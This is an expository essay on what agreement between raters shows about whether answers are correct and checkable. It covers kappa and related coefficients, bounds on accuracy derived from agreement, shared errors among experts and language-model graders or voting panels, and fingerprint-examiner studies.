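# Agreement between raters as evidence of how checkable a field's answers are

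## What agreement between raters measures, and what makes an answer checkable

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same items separately give the same answers. Researchers in psychology, medicine and content analysis have long measured it to check their data, and AI developers now do the same with the human judgments they use to train and test models. Where there is no answer key, people often use agreement among experts more loosely, as a sign of how checkable a field's answers are. They reason that if experts agree, their questions probably have right answers. The strength of that inference depends on what agreement statistics measure, which is narrower than the word "agreement" suggests.

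*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants can tell when to set aside a preference that a user has mentioned. In one item, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter, and the two versions differ in whether the user has plenty of credit or only enough for the self-serve urn. To check the materials, two people independently answered several questions about each of 400 such situations. They agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference should guide the answer, and 97.75% of the time on whether the user's request was natural and answerable. Kappa, a common statistic that corrects agreement for chance, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Although the two percentages were close, kappa was 0.985 for the preference question and −0.010 for the request question.

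The raw counts explain the gap. One rater found fault with three requests and the other with six, but they never faulted the same request. The 97.75% agreement therefore comes entirely from requests that both of them passed.

### Reliability, validity and ground truth

A rater is any person or model that judges an item, such as an annotator labelling text, a clinician reading a scan, a reviewer scoring a paper, a judge deciding a case, or a language model grading another model's output. The ground truth for an item is its correct answer, which does not depend on what the raters say. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, a study of how teams produce labelled data, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out that an item's ground truth may be unknown or contested, and that a single one may not exist.

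Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. Validity is how well those ratings capture what they are meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but always wrong. Similarly, two annotators who misread an instruction in the same way will agree, as will two model graders that both favor whichever answer comes first. Adding more raters of the same kind reduces random error but not the bias they share.

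If a thermometer's readings jump about, any one of them is nearly useless, but the average of many can be excellent. Likewise, low agreement between individual raters does not by itself rule out a good collective answer.

Reliability can mean agreement between different raters or self-agreement, which is how often one rater gives the same judgment on seeing the same item again. Researchers seldom measure self-agreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research reported it. Both kinds of reliability can vary within the same subject. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, writes that interrater reliability belongs to a particular set of raters using a particular instrument at a particular time, and that researchers have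 to establish it again for each new study. A claim such as "experts in this field agree 80% of the time" therefore leaves out which experts, items and rating form were involved.

Finally, verifiability is the degree to which a check that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions can show whether a proposed answer is right or wrong. A completed Sudoku grid is about as verifiable as an answer can be, because anyone can check its rows, columns and boxes, and their opinion of the solution doesn't affect the result.

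### Costly to check, and impossible to check

People use "hard to check" for different situations. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Proposing it takes seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Someone with enough money and time could run that check, whereas no amount of either would provide an equivalent check on which of two competent poems is better. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI systems, draws a related distinction: a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because it is hard to tell whether anyone has met a clear goal.

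Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Let X be the question as posed and Y the target output. Before anyone reads the question there is some amount of uncertainty about the output, which information theory writes as the entropy H(Y). Reading the question removes part of it, the mutual information I(X;Y). The ratio R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) is then the share of the uncertainty that the question resolves, and the shortfall splits in two:

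1 − R* = δr + δu

Here δr is the part that further information could remove, and δu is the part that depends on things with no fixed value, such as the reader's taste. When both are zero, the task is "fully verifiable", as with arithmetic or formal proofs. When only δr is above zero, the task is "ideally verifiable". Majumdar's examples are code with an ambiguous specification, which a clarification would settle, and medical diagnosis, where more tests can help. When δu is above zero, the task is "unverifiable", and his examples are creative writing and open-ended advice.

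This scheme does not account for the time and effort needed to check an answer. The question about the diet has a definite answer given enough data, so it belongs beside medical diagnosis, however many years the data take to collect. A long proof can be right or wrong as a matter of logic and still take a specialist months to check. Whether answers are definite is separate from how hard they are to check, and a field can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

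The equation also cannot sort real questions into its classes, because someone has to decide beforehand whether the missing information has a definite value. Majumdar's examples are plausible, but much of what a physician tells a patient is open-ended advice resting on a diagnosis, and it is not obvious how to classify it. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI, offers a rough test for whether a problem description is complete. Two experts read the description and each writes a checking program; the description is good enough if any solution that passes one program would also pass the other. This test also relies on agreement, but about how to check a solution, and once the programs exist the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For most questions in medicine, law or scholarship, nobody can write such a program, so people rely on whether experts agree about the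 answers.

### Kappa, and how common each answer is

The agreement rate, written Po for "observed", is the share of items on which the raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that two raters who barely look at the items will still agree most of the time if both nearly always say yes. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for this:

κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement expected if each rater answered at random but kept their own usual proportions of yes and no. The top of the fraction is the actual agreement beyond that level, and the bottom is the most agreement possible beyond it.

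Suppose two raters each answer yes or no on 100 items and agree on 90 of them. In five of the ten disagreements the first rater says yes, and in the other five the second does. Kappa then depends heavily on how the 90 agreements divide between yes and no. The last column gives AC1, an alternative coefficient explained below.

| Both yes | Both no | Splits | Po | Pe | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
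| 45 | 45 | 5 + 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 + 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 5 + 5 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the 45/45 case, each rater says yes to half the items, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the 85/5 case, each says yes to 90 items, and chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The raters' agreement could exceed chance by at most 0.18 and exceeds it by 0.08, so κ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. In the 90/0 case, each says yes to 95 items, and chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The raters' agreement is 0.005 below that, so κ = −0.005/0.095 = −0.05.

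This behavior of kappa reflects a real difference between the two cases. In the 85/5 case, each rater said no ten times, and five of those were on the same items. In the 90/0 case, each said no five times, never on the same item. If the rare answer is the one that matters (a tumor, a defective request), then raters who never give it to the same item have shown no common ability to spot it, whatever their agreement rate.

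The main problem with kappa is that when Pe is close to Po, a tiny change in the data moves it a long way. If the two PairPref raters had objected to one request in common, with their totals still at three and six, kappa would have been 0.21 instead of −0.01. On another question, both raters answered yes for all 400 situations, so kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Their lowest agreement rate was 87.72%, on which candidate replies were acceptable, but kappa for that question was a respectable 0.728.

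Other datasets show the same pattern. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports that two annotators gave identical scores for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. A version of kappa that gives credit for near misses was still −0.11, because nearly all the scores fell in one category. Statisticians call this low result despite high agreement the kappa paradox. The same kind of kappa reached 0.91 on a count whose values were spread across the range.

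One response is to change the chance term, Pe. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that keeps the rest of kappa's formula. For yes/no answers, its Pe is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes answers among both raters' answers combined. In the 85/5 case, Pe is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88, about twice the kappa for the same hundred items.

The gap comes from the two coefficients' different models of luck. Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement* that, for yes/no answers, AC1's chance term and the term p² + (1 − p)² add up to exactly one. Here they are 0.18 and 0.82. Under kappa's model, raters who nearly always say yes would agree mostly by luck, while under AC1's model hardly any of their agreement is luck. The AC1 term can be read as assuming that raters guess on only a share of items, 4p(1 − p), which shrinks as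 one answer becomes dominant, and that two guessers agree half the time. The data alone cannot show which model is correct.

Menzner and Leidner also point out that AC1 can be positive for raters who ignore the items altogether. Two people who each say yes at random 90% of the time will agree on about 82 items in 100, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. The AC1 of 0.88 in the 85/5 case looks less impressive beside that 0.78. In the 90/0 case, random raters who said yes as often as the actual pair would score 0.895 on AC1, slightly more than the pair's 0.890.

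The choice between kappa and Gwet's coefficient is therefore disputed. *From Judgments to Issues* presents Gwet's coefficient, in a version for graded scales, as the more accurate measure of its annotators' agreement. Menzner and Leidner agree with Vach and Gerke (2023) that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original estimate. They advise researchers to choose a coefficient before seeing the results and to publish the raw agreement and the frequency of each answer alongside it. The worked cases above favor their view. Menzner and Leidner add that agreement on the common answer sometimes deserves full credit. For example, an aircraft engineer who leaves nearly every box on a defect checklist unticked has confirmed something about each part. This depends on whether the engineer considered every box, which no coefficient can show.

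### More raters, and ratings on a scale

Cohen's kappa handles two raters and a fixed set of categories. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can count small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. It is defined as α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha also depends on how common each answer is, and for the three cases above it comes to 0.80, 0.45 and −0.05.

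For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items. Suppose reviewers score a set of essays, and real differences between the essays contribute a variance of 4, differences in how harsh the reviewers are contribute 1, and everything else contributes 3. The ICC is then 4/(4 + 1 + 3) = 0.50.

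*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists six common variants of the ICC. They differ in whether they describe one rater or the average of several, and in whether a constant difference in harshness counts against the raters. With the numbers above, the average of four reviewers has an ICC of 4/(4 + 4/4) = 0.80, and a single reviewer has an ICC of 0.57 if harshness does not count. Stemler treats the issue of harshness as a distinction between consensus and consistency. A rater who always scores two points below a colleague never agrees with the colleague's scores but ranks the essays identically. A published ICC means little unless the reader knows which variant it is. The ICC also falls when the items are very alike, even if the raters are no worse, because its numerator measures the differences between items.

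Authors often describe kappa values in words, usually with terms from Landis and Koch (1977), who called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and anything above 0.60 "substantial". These thresholds are conventions, and James notes that they are not universally accepted. A more basic problem, according to Stemler, is that kappas from different studies can't be meaningfully compared unless each answer was equally common in both. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement is substantial for the 45/45 raters and moderate for the 85/5 raters, though both pairs agreed on 90 items in 100. Stemler also reports another rule of thumb, an agreement rate of at least 70%, which even the 90/0 raters meet.

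### Agreement without an answer key

Despite these complications, agreement has a great practical advantage over accuracy because it can be measured without an answer key, using only a second rater. The people who need raters usually have no key. As Harvey and colleagues observe, a team that had the ground truth for every item would not need annotators.

It is then easy to treat agreement as truth. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects, describe how this usually happens. A team collects several ratings per item, keeps the majority answer, and calls it a "silver label". When later work scores people or models against that label, a lone dissenter counts as wrong even when they are right. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because careless raters, an incomplete question, or the lack of a single right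 answer can all produce it.

A definition can also substitute agreement for truth. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The first property he lists for a verifiable task is objective truth, which he defines as "everyone agrees what good solutions are". For Sudoku, agreement and truth coincide because anyone can check the grid. But universal agreement on a question with no such check would also fit this definition.

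Most of the annotation managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement, though several said that high agreement does not imply correct labels. They sought it because outsiders would not accept the data without it; one spoke of "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. Ten interviews with researchers in North America cannot establish how common this is, but one interview shows how the pressure can affect the data. A researcher's team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman having wanted sex. When they coded sentence by sentence, the coders struggled to decide whether an interrupted exchange counted once or three times. The team switched to longer passages because that would raise agreement. It then recorded a claim that the court heard three times as a single instance, although the researcher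 herself said that repetition is part of what gives such a claim its force.

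## What agreement can and cannot show about correctness

Agreement gives some information about correctness, but how much depends on what else is known about the raters. The simplest case is a set of yes/no questions that each have one right answer.

Suppose two raters answer the whole set and agree on a share A of it. Where they disagree, one is right and the other is wrong, so their average accuracy on those items is exactly one half. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy over the whole set is lowest if every shared answer is wrong and highest if every shared answer is right:

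(1 − A)/2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ (1 + A)/2

If the raters agree on 71.4% of the items, their average accuracy can be anywhere from 14.3% to 85.7%. If they agree on every item, it can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that when two experts disagree, they cannot both be fully correct. We can know this without an answer key, although the disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. Complete agreement doesn't prove that either expert is accurate, because both could have given the same wrong answers.

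One of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples is MT-Bench, a dataset in which human experts compared pairs of chatbot answers and agreed about 80% of the time. By the formula above, two such experts can average at most 90% accuracy. The experts could also declare a tie. With three possible answers, two experts who disagree may both be wrong, so the lower limit on their average accuracy drops to zero, while the upper limit doesn't change. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that anyone who publishes an answer key built from disagreeing experts should report what accuracy their disagreements allow.

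All of this assumes that a right answer exists. If the choice between two chatbot answers is a matter of taste, disagreement between raters does not show that any of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that logic alone cannot settle whether a test has an answer key.

### Adding independent errors

Getting from a range to an estimate takes an assumption about how the raters' errors relate. The usual one is independence, which means that whether one rater errs on an item has no bearing on whether the other does. Suppose also that both raters are right with the same probability p, and that p is above one half. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

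A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. When A is 71.4%, p is about 83%. The two raters are then both right on 68% of the items and both wrong on 3%, so an answer they share is right about 96% of the time.

| Agreement rate | Possible average accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% to 80% | 72.4% |
| 71.4% | 14.3% to 85.7% | 82.7% |
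| 80% | 10% to 90% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 5% to 95% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 0% to 100% | 100% |

The assumption that p, each rater's chance of being right, is above one half has to come from outside the data, because two raters who are each right 17% of the time also agree on 71.4% of items.

The assumption of equal accuracy is easier to drop, provided there is a third rater. Under independence, 2A − 1 for any pair equals the product of the two raters' values of 2p − 1, where A is the pair's agreement rate and p is a rater's accuracy. Three agreement rates are therefore enough to calculate three accuracies. For example, if the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, and the raters do better than chance, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Statisticians have estimated accuracy without an answer key in roughly this way since 1979, when Dawid and Skene applied the idea to doctors.

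Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and it can fail even when raters share no misconception. Suppose half the items are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half so hard that everyone guesses. The raters are then right on 75% of items and also agree on 75%, but the formula would give an accuracy of 85%. Independence fails here because the raters find the same items hard, even though they don't influence each other.

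This makes shared error difficult to detect in real data. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes ten experts who voted on the same kinds of comparisons. In 44 of the 45 possible pairs, the two experts disagreed less often than independent errors would predict. That count is weaker evidence of a shared criterion than it looks, because 4–9% of simulations also reached 44 pairs when the simulated experts shared no criterion but found some comparisons harder than others. The researchers therefore based their test on the size of the gap between actual and predicted disagreement instead of the number of pairs.

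The accuracy estimated from agreement depends heavily on whether the raters' errors are independent. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the raters always err together. The formula then generalizes to A = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). With agreement still at 71.4%, a correlation of 0.3 lowers the estimated accuracy from 83% to 71%. A correlation of 0.43 lowers it to 50%, the same as random guessing.

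### Is human agreement a ceiling for models?

People often say that a model cannot be expected to do better than the rate at which humans agree. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on how well a classifier can perform. The classifier did barely better than chance on the paper's Albanian and Spanish tweets, and the annotators agreed with each other about as poorly.

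The independence formula can test the claim that raters' agreement with each other sets a ceiling on a model's agreement with them. Take two raters who are each right 83% of the time and agree with each other on 71.4% of items. A perfect model agrees with a rater whenever that rater is right, which is 83% of the time, so it exceeds the supposed ceiling by almost 12 points. More generally, if each rater has accuracy p, a model with accuracy m agrees with each rater at a rate of mp + (1 − m)(1 − p), which exceeds the raters' agreement with each other whenever m is greater than p. The 71.4% is therefore the score of a model exactly as accurate as the raters. Richie, Grover and Tsui used simulations to reject the ceiling in a 2022 paper, which *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites.

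The Twitter result may still reflect a practical problem, since a classifier can learn little from labels on which people hardly agree. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an older study of marking noun phrases in text, makes a related claim about accuracy rather than agreement between annotators. It treats each annotator's score against a reference standard as effectively an upper bound for any system trained on that person's labels. The seven annotators scored between 84 and 93, and the systems came close to their annotators' scores. The bound isn't strict, though, because a system that sees many examples can average out some of its annotator's random mistakes.

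A model that beats human agreement is not necessarily better than the humans. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that models labelling brain recordings as normal or abnormal did better on one dataset than the usual agreement between specialists would suggest was possible. Its explanation is that a single team labelled the whole dataset, and a model can learn to reproduce one team's judgment, which would include its mistakes.

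*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a more recent case, reports an average kappa of 0.59 between the better of two model graders and an expert, compared with 0.48 between two experts. If errors were independent, this would suggest that the grader was more accurate than the experts. The paper does not draw that conclusion and describes the result as alignment with a noisy panel. That seems right, because a grader that had picked up the experts' shared biases would get the same numbers.

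When raters agree only weakly, it is also unclear whose judgments a model should match. For *Selective Reception* (2026), a study of commentaries on the medieval scholar Nachmanides, two specialists agreed only weakly on whether a computer had correctly extracted claims from the texts. The study concludes that this does not set a fixed upper limit on interpretive accuracy, but also that neither specialist's judgments can be assumed correct.

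### The square-root limit

For ratings on a scale, the corresponding question is how closely one rater can track the truth, given how closely raters track each other. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a formula by Hogarth that helps to answer it. Let v be the average correlation between one rater and the truth, and r the average correlation between two raters. If their ratings are equally spread out, the average of J raters correlates with the truth at

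v√J / √(1 + (J − 1)r)

Because no correlation can exceed 1, v (each rater's correlation with the truth) can be at most √((1 + r)/2) for two raters who correlate with each other at r. As more raters with the same v and r join, the limit falls toward √r. This is the source of the textbook rule that a rating's correlation with the truth cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. Under that rule, raters who correlate with each other at 0.50 can correlate with the truth at no more than 0.71, and at 0.25 the limit is 0.50. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, so a rater can correlate more strongly with the truth than with a colleague, which is the argument against the human ceiling applied to ratings on a scale.

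The square-root rule treats whatever is peculiar to one rater as noise, but sometimes it is knowledge. Suppose a company's profit is the sum of domestic and foreign profits, which vary equally and independently, and that one analyst sees only the domestic figures and another only the foreign ones. Their estimates have a correlation of zero, so the rule implies that neither can track total profit. Yet each has a correlation of 0.71 with total profit, and together they predict it perfectly. The two-rater limit still holds, because √((1 + 0)/2) is 0.71. The square-root rule fails because there are no further analysts who know something new and equally useful.

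When raters have different information, a rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings gives a safer limit on accuracy than their agreement with other raters. Analysts working from different figures may disagree, but each would give the same estimate on seeing the same figures again, so this limit correctly allows for high accuracy. A rater's failure to repeat their own ratings is much stronger evidence of inaccuracy than a disagreement with a colleague who has other information.

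In any case, the rule only sets a maximum, and raters who share a bias can fall far below it.

### Why experts agree

In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert forms an opinion by adding up weighted cues, such as medical test results or past sales, plus some random noise. The correlation between two experts' opinions depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar the two sets of weights are, and how much noise there is. In most realistic cases, the correlation between cues matters most. If all the cues point the same way, two experts can weight them quite differently and still reach nearly the same opinion.

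Experts may agree because they are right. If two experts' judgments both correlate strongly with the truth, they must also correlate with each other to some degree. Broomell and Budescu calculated the minimum correlation between experts that their accuracy would require. In their examples, this minimum was never above 0.5, and the correlation their model predicted was always at least halfway from the minimum to 1. Accuracy therefore explained little of the agreement. They argue that if the cues are poor predictors of the outcome, even a moderate correlation suggests that the experts are too similar to be worth consulting together.

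In a test of the model, 16 self-described baseball experts estimated the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. The group whose statistics correlated most strongly with one another (0.74 on average) also agreed most, with a correlation of 0.88 between experts. The group with the least correlated statistics (0.27) agreed least, at 0.61. The model's predictions for the four groups were within 0.08 of the results. The test was small and its setting was built to match the model, but it shows agreement changing with the information people were given.

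Overlapping information also reduces the value of a consensus. In an earlier study that Broomell and Budescu describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. A standard formula, J/(1 + (J − 1)r), gives the number of independent experts equivalent to a panel of J experts whose forecasts have an average correlation of r. The 13 at *Time* were equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts, and adding any number of similar colleagues would not raise that figure above 1.7.

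Training can increase agreement without improving accuracy. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports poor reliability among experts who rated AI responses about mental health, even after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. According to the paper, simply extending such sessions may not solve the problem, because if experts talk until they agree, their ratings may reflect conformity to the group rather than their own professional judgment.

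### When models agree

AI developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several, so shared error has become a practical problem for them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simple case of two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

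e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different developers helped little. When the researchers used one type of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type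 of classifier it rose slightly. Differences in accuracy between the models mattered more than which family they came from.

Pairing each claim with its opposite can also catch some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept the claim that 61 is less than 72 and also the claim that it is greater, they must share an error, and we can tell without checking which claim is true. The method misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

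*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful. Five open models from three families answered each yes/no or true/false question 25 times. The test used 35 very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 questions from each of three other benchmarks, which covered reading and facts, common sense, and future events. The researchers compared five ways of combining the answers, including a majority vote and votes weighted by the models' stated confidence. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and on future events all five performed at chance.

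One model was right on 11.7% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam when it answered once and 8.7% when it took a majority vote over its own answers, although guessing would have scored 50%. However, the exam's creators had discarded questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains why most models are wrong on the rest. On the factual questions, voting raised another model's accuracy from 74% to 80%. With only 100 questions, the uncertainty on the 80% runs from 72% to 88%, so the results don't rule out a modest benefit from voting on ordinary questions.

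In their most informative experiment, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told each model to choose A, B, C or D after reading one. Kappa between some pairs of models was well above zero, and the correlation reached 0.35. A shared tendency to answer A would not explain this, since kappa corrects for it. Something in the strings pushed different models toward the same choice. Because no choice was correct, the agreement cannot come from knowledge, and the researchers attribute it to biases the models share.

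Other studies have found the same problem on real questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

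The evidence from forecasting is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and compares it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But the human range comes from earlier work, and a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about consensus. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, without seeing one another's work, and Liu used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions from a single model. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method picked a correct solution for 56.7%, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 candidates. No selection method could have done better, because the other problems had no correct candidate.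 On another set of 500 mathematics problems, the four models all agreed on 85%, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that combining answers works in mathematics because a separate check can filter out the wrong ones. Liu's results count against that explanation, since the panel had no such check. Whether combining answers works seems to depend mostly on how many wrong answers are available. Two models that are both wrong always agree on a yes/no question, but they usually give different answers to a problem whose answer could be almost any number. If two models with independent errors are each right 40% of the time, the answer they agree on is right only 31% of the time for a yes/no question, but 98% of the time if wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 possibilities.

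Liu's other results fit this account. When all four models agreed, they were right only 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions and 70.2% on a general-knowledge test, both multiple-choice. On the general-knowledge test, which offers up to ten options, all four gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions. Limited options were one cause of such errors, but on some of the science questions that all four models got wrong, they had also applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use.

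The two studies also measured success differently. Liu mainly compared the panel with repeated answers from one model, and concedes that voting does not beat the strongest panel member when members differ greatly in strength. Some of the gain could therefore come from adding better models. But when a further experiment held accuracy and panel size fixed, different models still beat repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the competition problems. Agreement between models can therefore be strong evidence of correctness when wrong answers tend to differ, but it is much weaker evidence when a question has few options or one especially tempting mistake.

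### Heresy and fingerprints

People can also agree reliably on questions where their agreement is no evidence that they are right. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Experts Agree* gives the example of priests who agree on which statements are heretical. Their agreement may show that they apply the same doctrine, but it does not show that the doctrine is true, or that anyone should let them punish heretics. Hanson adds that psychiatrists could agree perfectly on diagnoses if they secretly based them on hair color, in which case kappa would be 1 but the diagnoses would be worthless.

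Fingerprint comparison shows the reverse, since each question has a definite answer but experts often disagree on it. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, used prints collected under controlled conditions, so they knew which pairs came from the same finger. In their first test, 169 examiners each received about 100 pairs, each with one print like those left at crime scenes and one clean reference print. For each pair, examiners could declare a match, rule one out, or call the evidence inconclusive. They declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different fingers, and ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger.

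Despite that low rate of false matches, the examiners' decisions varied a good deal. In only 73% of pairs from the same finger did at least 90% of examiners agree on whether to declare a match or call the evidence inconclusive. In pairs from different fingers, the same level of agreement on whether to rule out a match occurred in only 56%. Most of the disagreement was about whether the prints contained enough information to reach a conclusion. Whether two prints came from the same finger has a definite answer, but there is no answer key for whether the information is sufficient, so, as Ulery and colleagues point out, a second examiner's decision has to be used instead.

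Seven months later, 72 of the examiners judged some of the same pairs again without being told they were repeats. They repeated about 90% of their matches and exclusions, and they mostly changed their minds on pairs where examiners had disagreed with one another. Much of the disagreement therefore came from borderline cases rather than lasting differences between examiners.

A later test, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), used reference prints from searches of an FBI database. Such searches can turn up very similar prints from different people. The 156 examiners received 100 pairs each (To and Cuellar, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, 2026). False matches remained well under 1%.

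The 2012 study also shows how far examiners share their errors. No two examiners made the same false match, and none of the four false matches that were retested was repeated. Missed matches were more likely to be repeated. The retested examiners had wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches in the first test, so if their errors were independent, a second examiner would repeat a given miss about 9% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated that this happens 19% of the time. A second examiner who didn't know the first decision would therefore catch about 81% of misses, but in the remaining cases both examiners would agree on the wrong answer.

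## Three causes of disagreement and the tests that tell them apart

Much of the disagreement between fingerprint examiners came from borderline prints, on which the same examiner might reach a different decision seven months later. Raters in other fields may disagree because the question leaves something out, or because it has no single right answer. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), a study of subjective labelling tasks, points out that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do not distinguish between these causes.

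Rater noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same item, between raters or within one rater over time. If two birdwatchers look at a photograph of a crow and one calls it a raven, that birdwatcher is wrong. An underspecified question leaves out information or criteria needed to settle its answer. "Can I take ibuprofen?" has one answer for most healthy adults and another for someone with kidney disease. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how AI models handle health conversations, also contains gaps of this kind. A question has plural answers when several incompatible answers are each defensible and no fact settles which is right. Two friends who disagree about whether a joke is too cruel for a wedding speech may both know everything relevant. Philosophers call this "faultless disagreement".

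A question is underspecified, rather than open to plural answers, if the detail it leaves out already exists. "Is this applicant experienced enough?" is underspecified if the employer has a minimum in mind but hasn't stated it. If the employer has no minimum, and several would be equally reasonable, the question has plural answers until someone chooses a minimum.

### One agreement rate, three causes

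Suppose many raters answer a long list of yes/no questions, with yes and no equally common, and two raters agree on 75% of the questions on average. Each of the three causes could produce that figure.

When noisy raters cause the disagreement, every question has a right answer, and each rater independently finds it 85.4% of the time. Two raters are both right on 72.9% of the questions and both wrong on 2.1%, so they agree on 75%.

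In the missing-fact case, half the questions are complete, and every rater answers them correctly. The other half omit a fact, and each rater guesses it as if by tossing a coin. Two raters therefore agree on all the complete questions and about half the incomplete ones, so the expected agreement rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

When the raters form two equal camps, everyone again gives the same answer to half the questions. On the other half, the camps always give opposite answers, both defensible. Two raters from the same camp agree on every question and two from different camps agree on half, so agreement averages 75%.

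Kappa is 0.50 in all three cases, so correcting for chance doesn't tell them apart, but further tests do, as the table shows. The table includes a variant in which each rater fills the gap by habit, for example by always assuming that a patient is a healthy adult, and the pool is split evenly between two habits.

| | Noisy raters | Missing fact, fresh guesses | Missing fact, fixed habits | Two camps |
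|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another rater | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement with one's own earlier answers | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement between raters who have the missing fact | 75% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Split in a very large pool | 85 to 15 on every question | half unanimous, half 50 to 50 | half unanimous, half 50 to 50 | half unanimous, half 50 to 50 |
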